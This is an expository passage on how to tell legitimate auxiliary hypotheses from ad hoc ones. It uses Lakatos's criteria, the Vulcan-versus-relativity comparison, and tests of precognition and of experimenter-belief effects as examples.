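Costa calculates how much this failure counts against Vulcan. Einstein's general relativity predicts the 43 arcseconds without any adjustment. Even without the failed searches, it makes the observed value about 400 times as probable as Newton's theory with Vulcan does. Including the searches raises the factor to more than 10¹⁷. That figure depends on assumptions about very rare errors and shouldn't be taken literally, but the evidence clearly favors general relativity, because a planet large enough to explain Mercury's orbit should have been visible.

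Proposing Vulcan was as reasonable as proposing Neptune, but astronomers later found only Neptune. The philosopher Imre Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its adjustments lead to correct new predictions, and degenerating if they only protect the theory. A legitimate adjustment therefore identifies something that people can look for separately from the result it explains, and its supporters give it up if a good search finds nothing.

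By this standard, some adjustments to the precognition hypothesis are legitimate. In Bem's meta-analysis, tasks that required fast responses gave an average effect size of 0.11, and slow ones only 0.03. Someone who thinks precognition works mainly in fast tasks can preregister an experiment to test that.

The claim about sceptical experimenters is also testable in its simple form, because if it is true, believers should get more hits. Kekecs and colleagues measured every experimenter's belief in the paranormal. Most scored low, but a laboratory in Padua whose leader and experimenter were both believers contributed 5,188 trials. Across all the laboratories, belief made almost no difference to the hit rate. However, the margin of error allows a gap of about two percentage points between the strongest believer and the strongest sceptic, so this was not a severe test. Supporters could improve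 on it by saying in advance how many extra hits a believer should get.

In another version, any researcher involved may influence the result without knowing it, from any distance and at any time. The project's supplement calls this effect "unmeasurable by nature", because anyone trying to measure it might also influence the measurement. Supporters of this version have nothing to look for, so they can never discover that the effect doesn't exist, as astronomers discovered that Vulcan doesn't.
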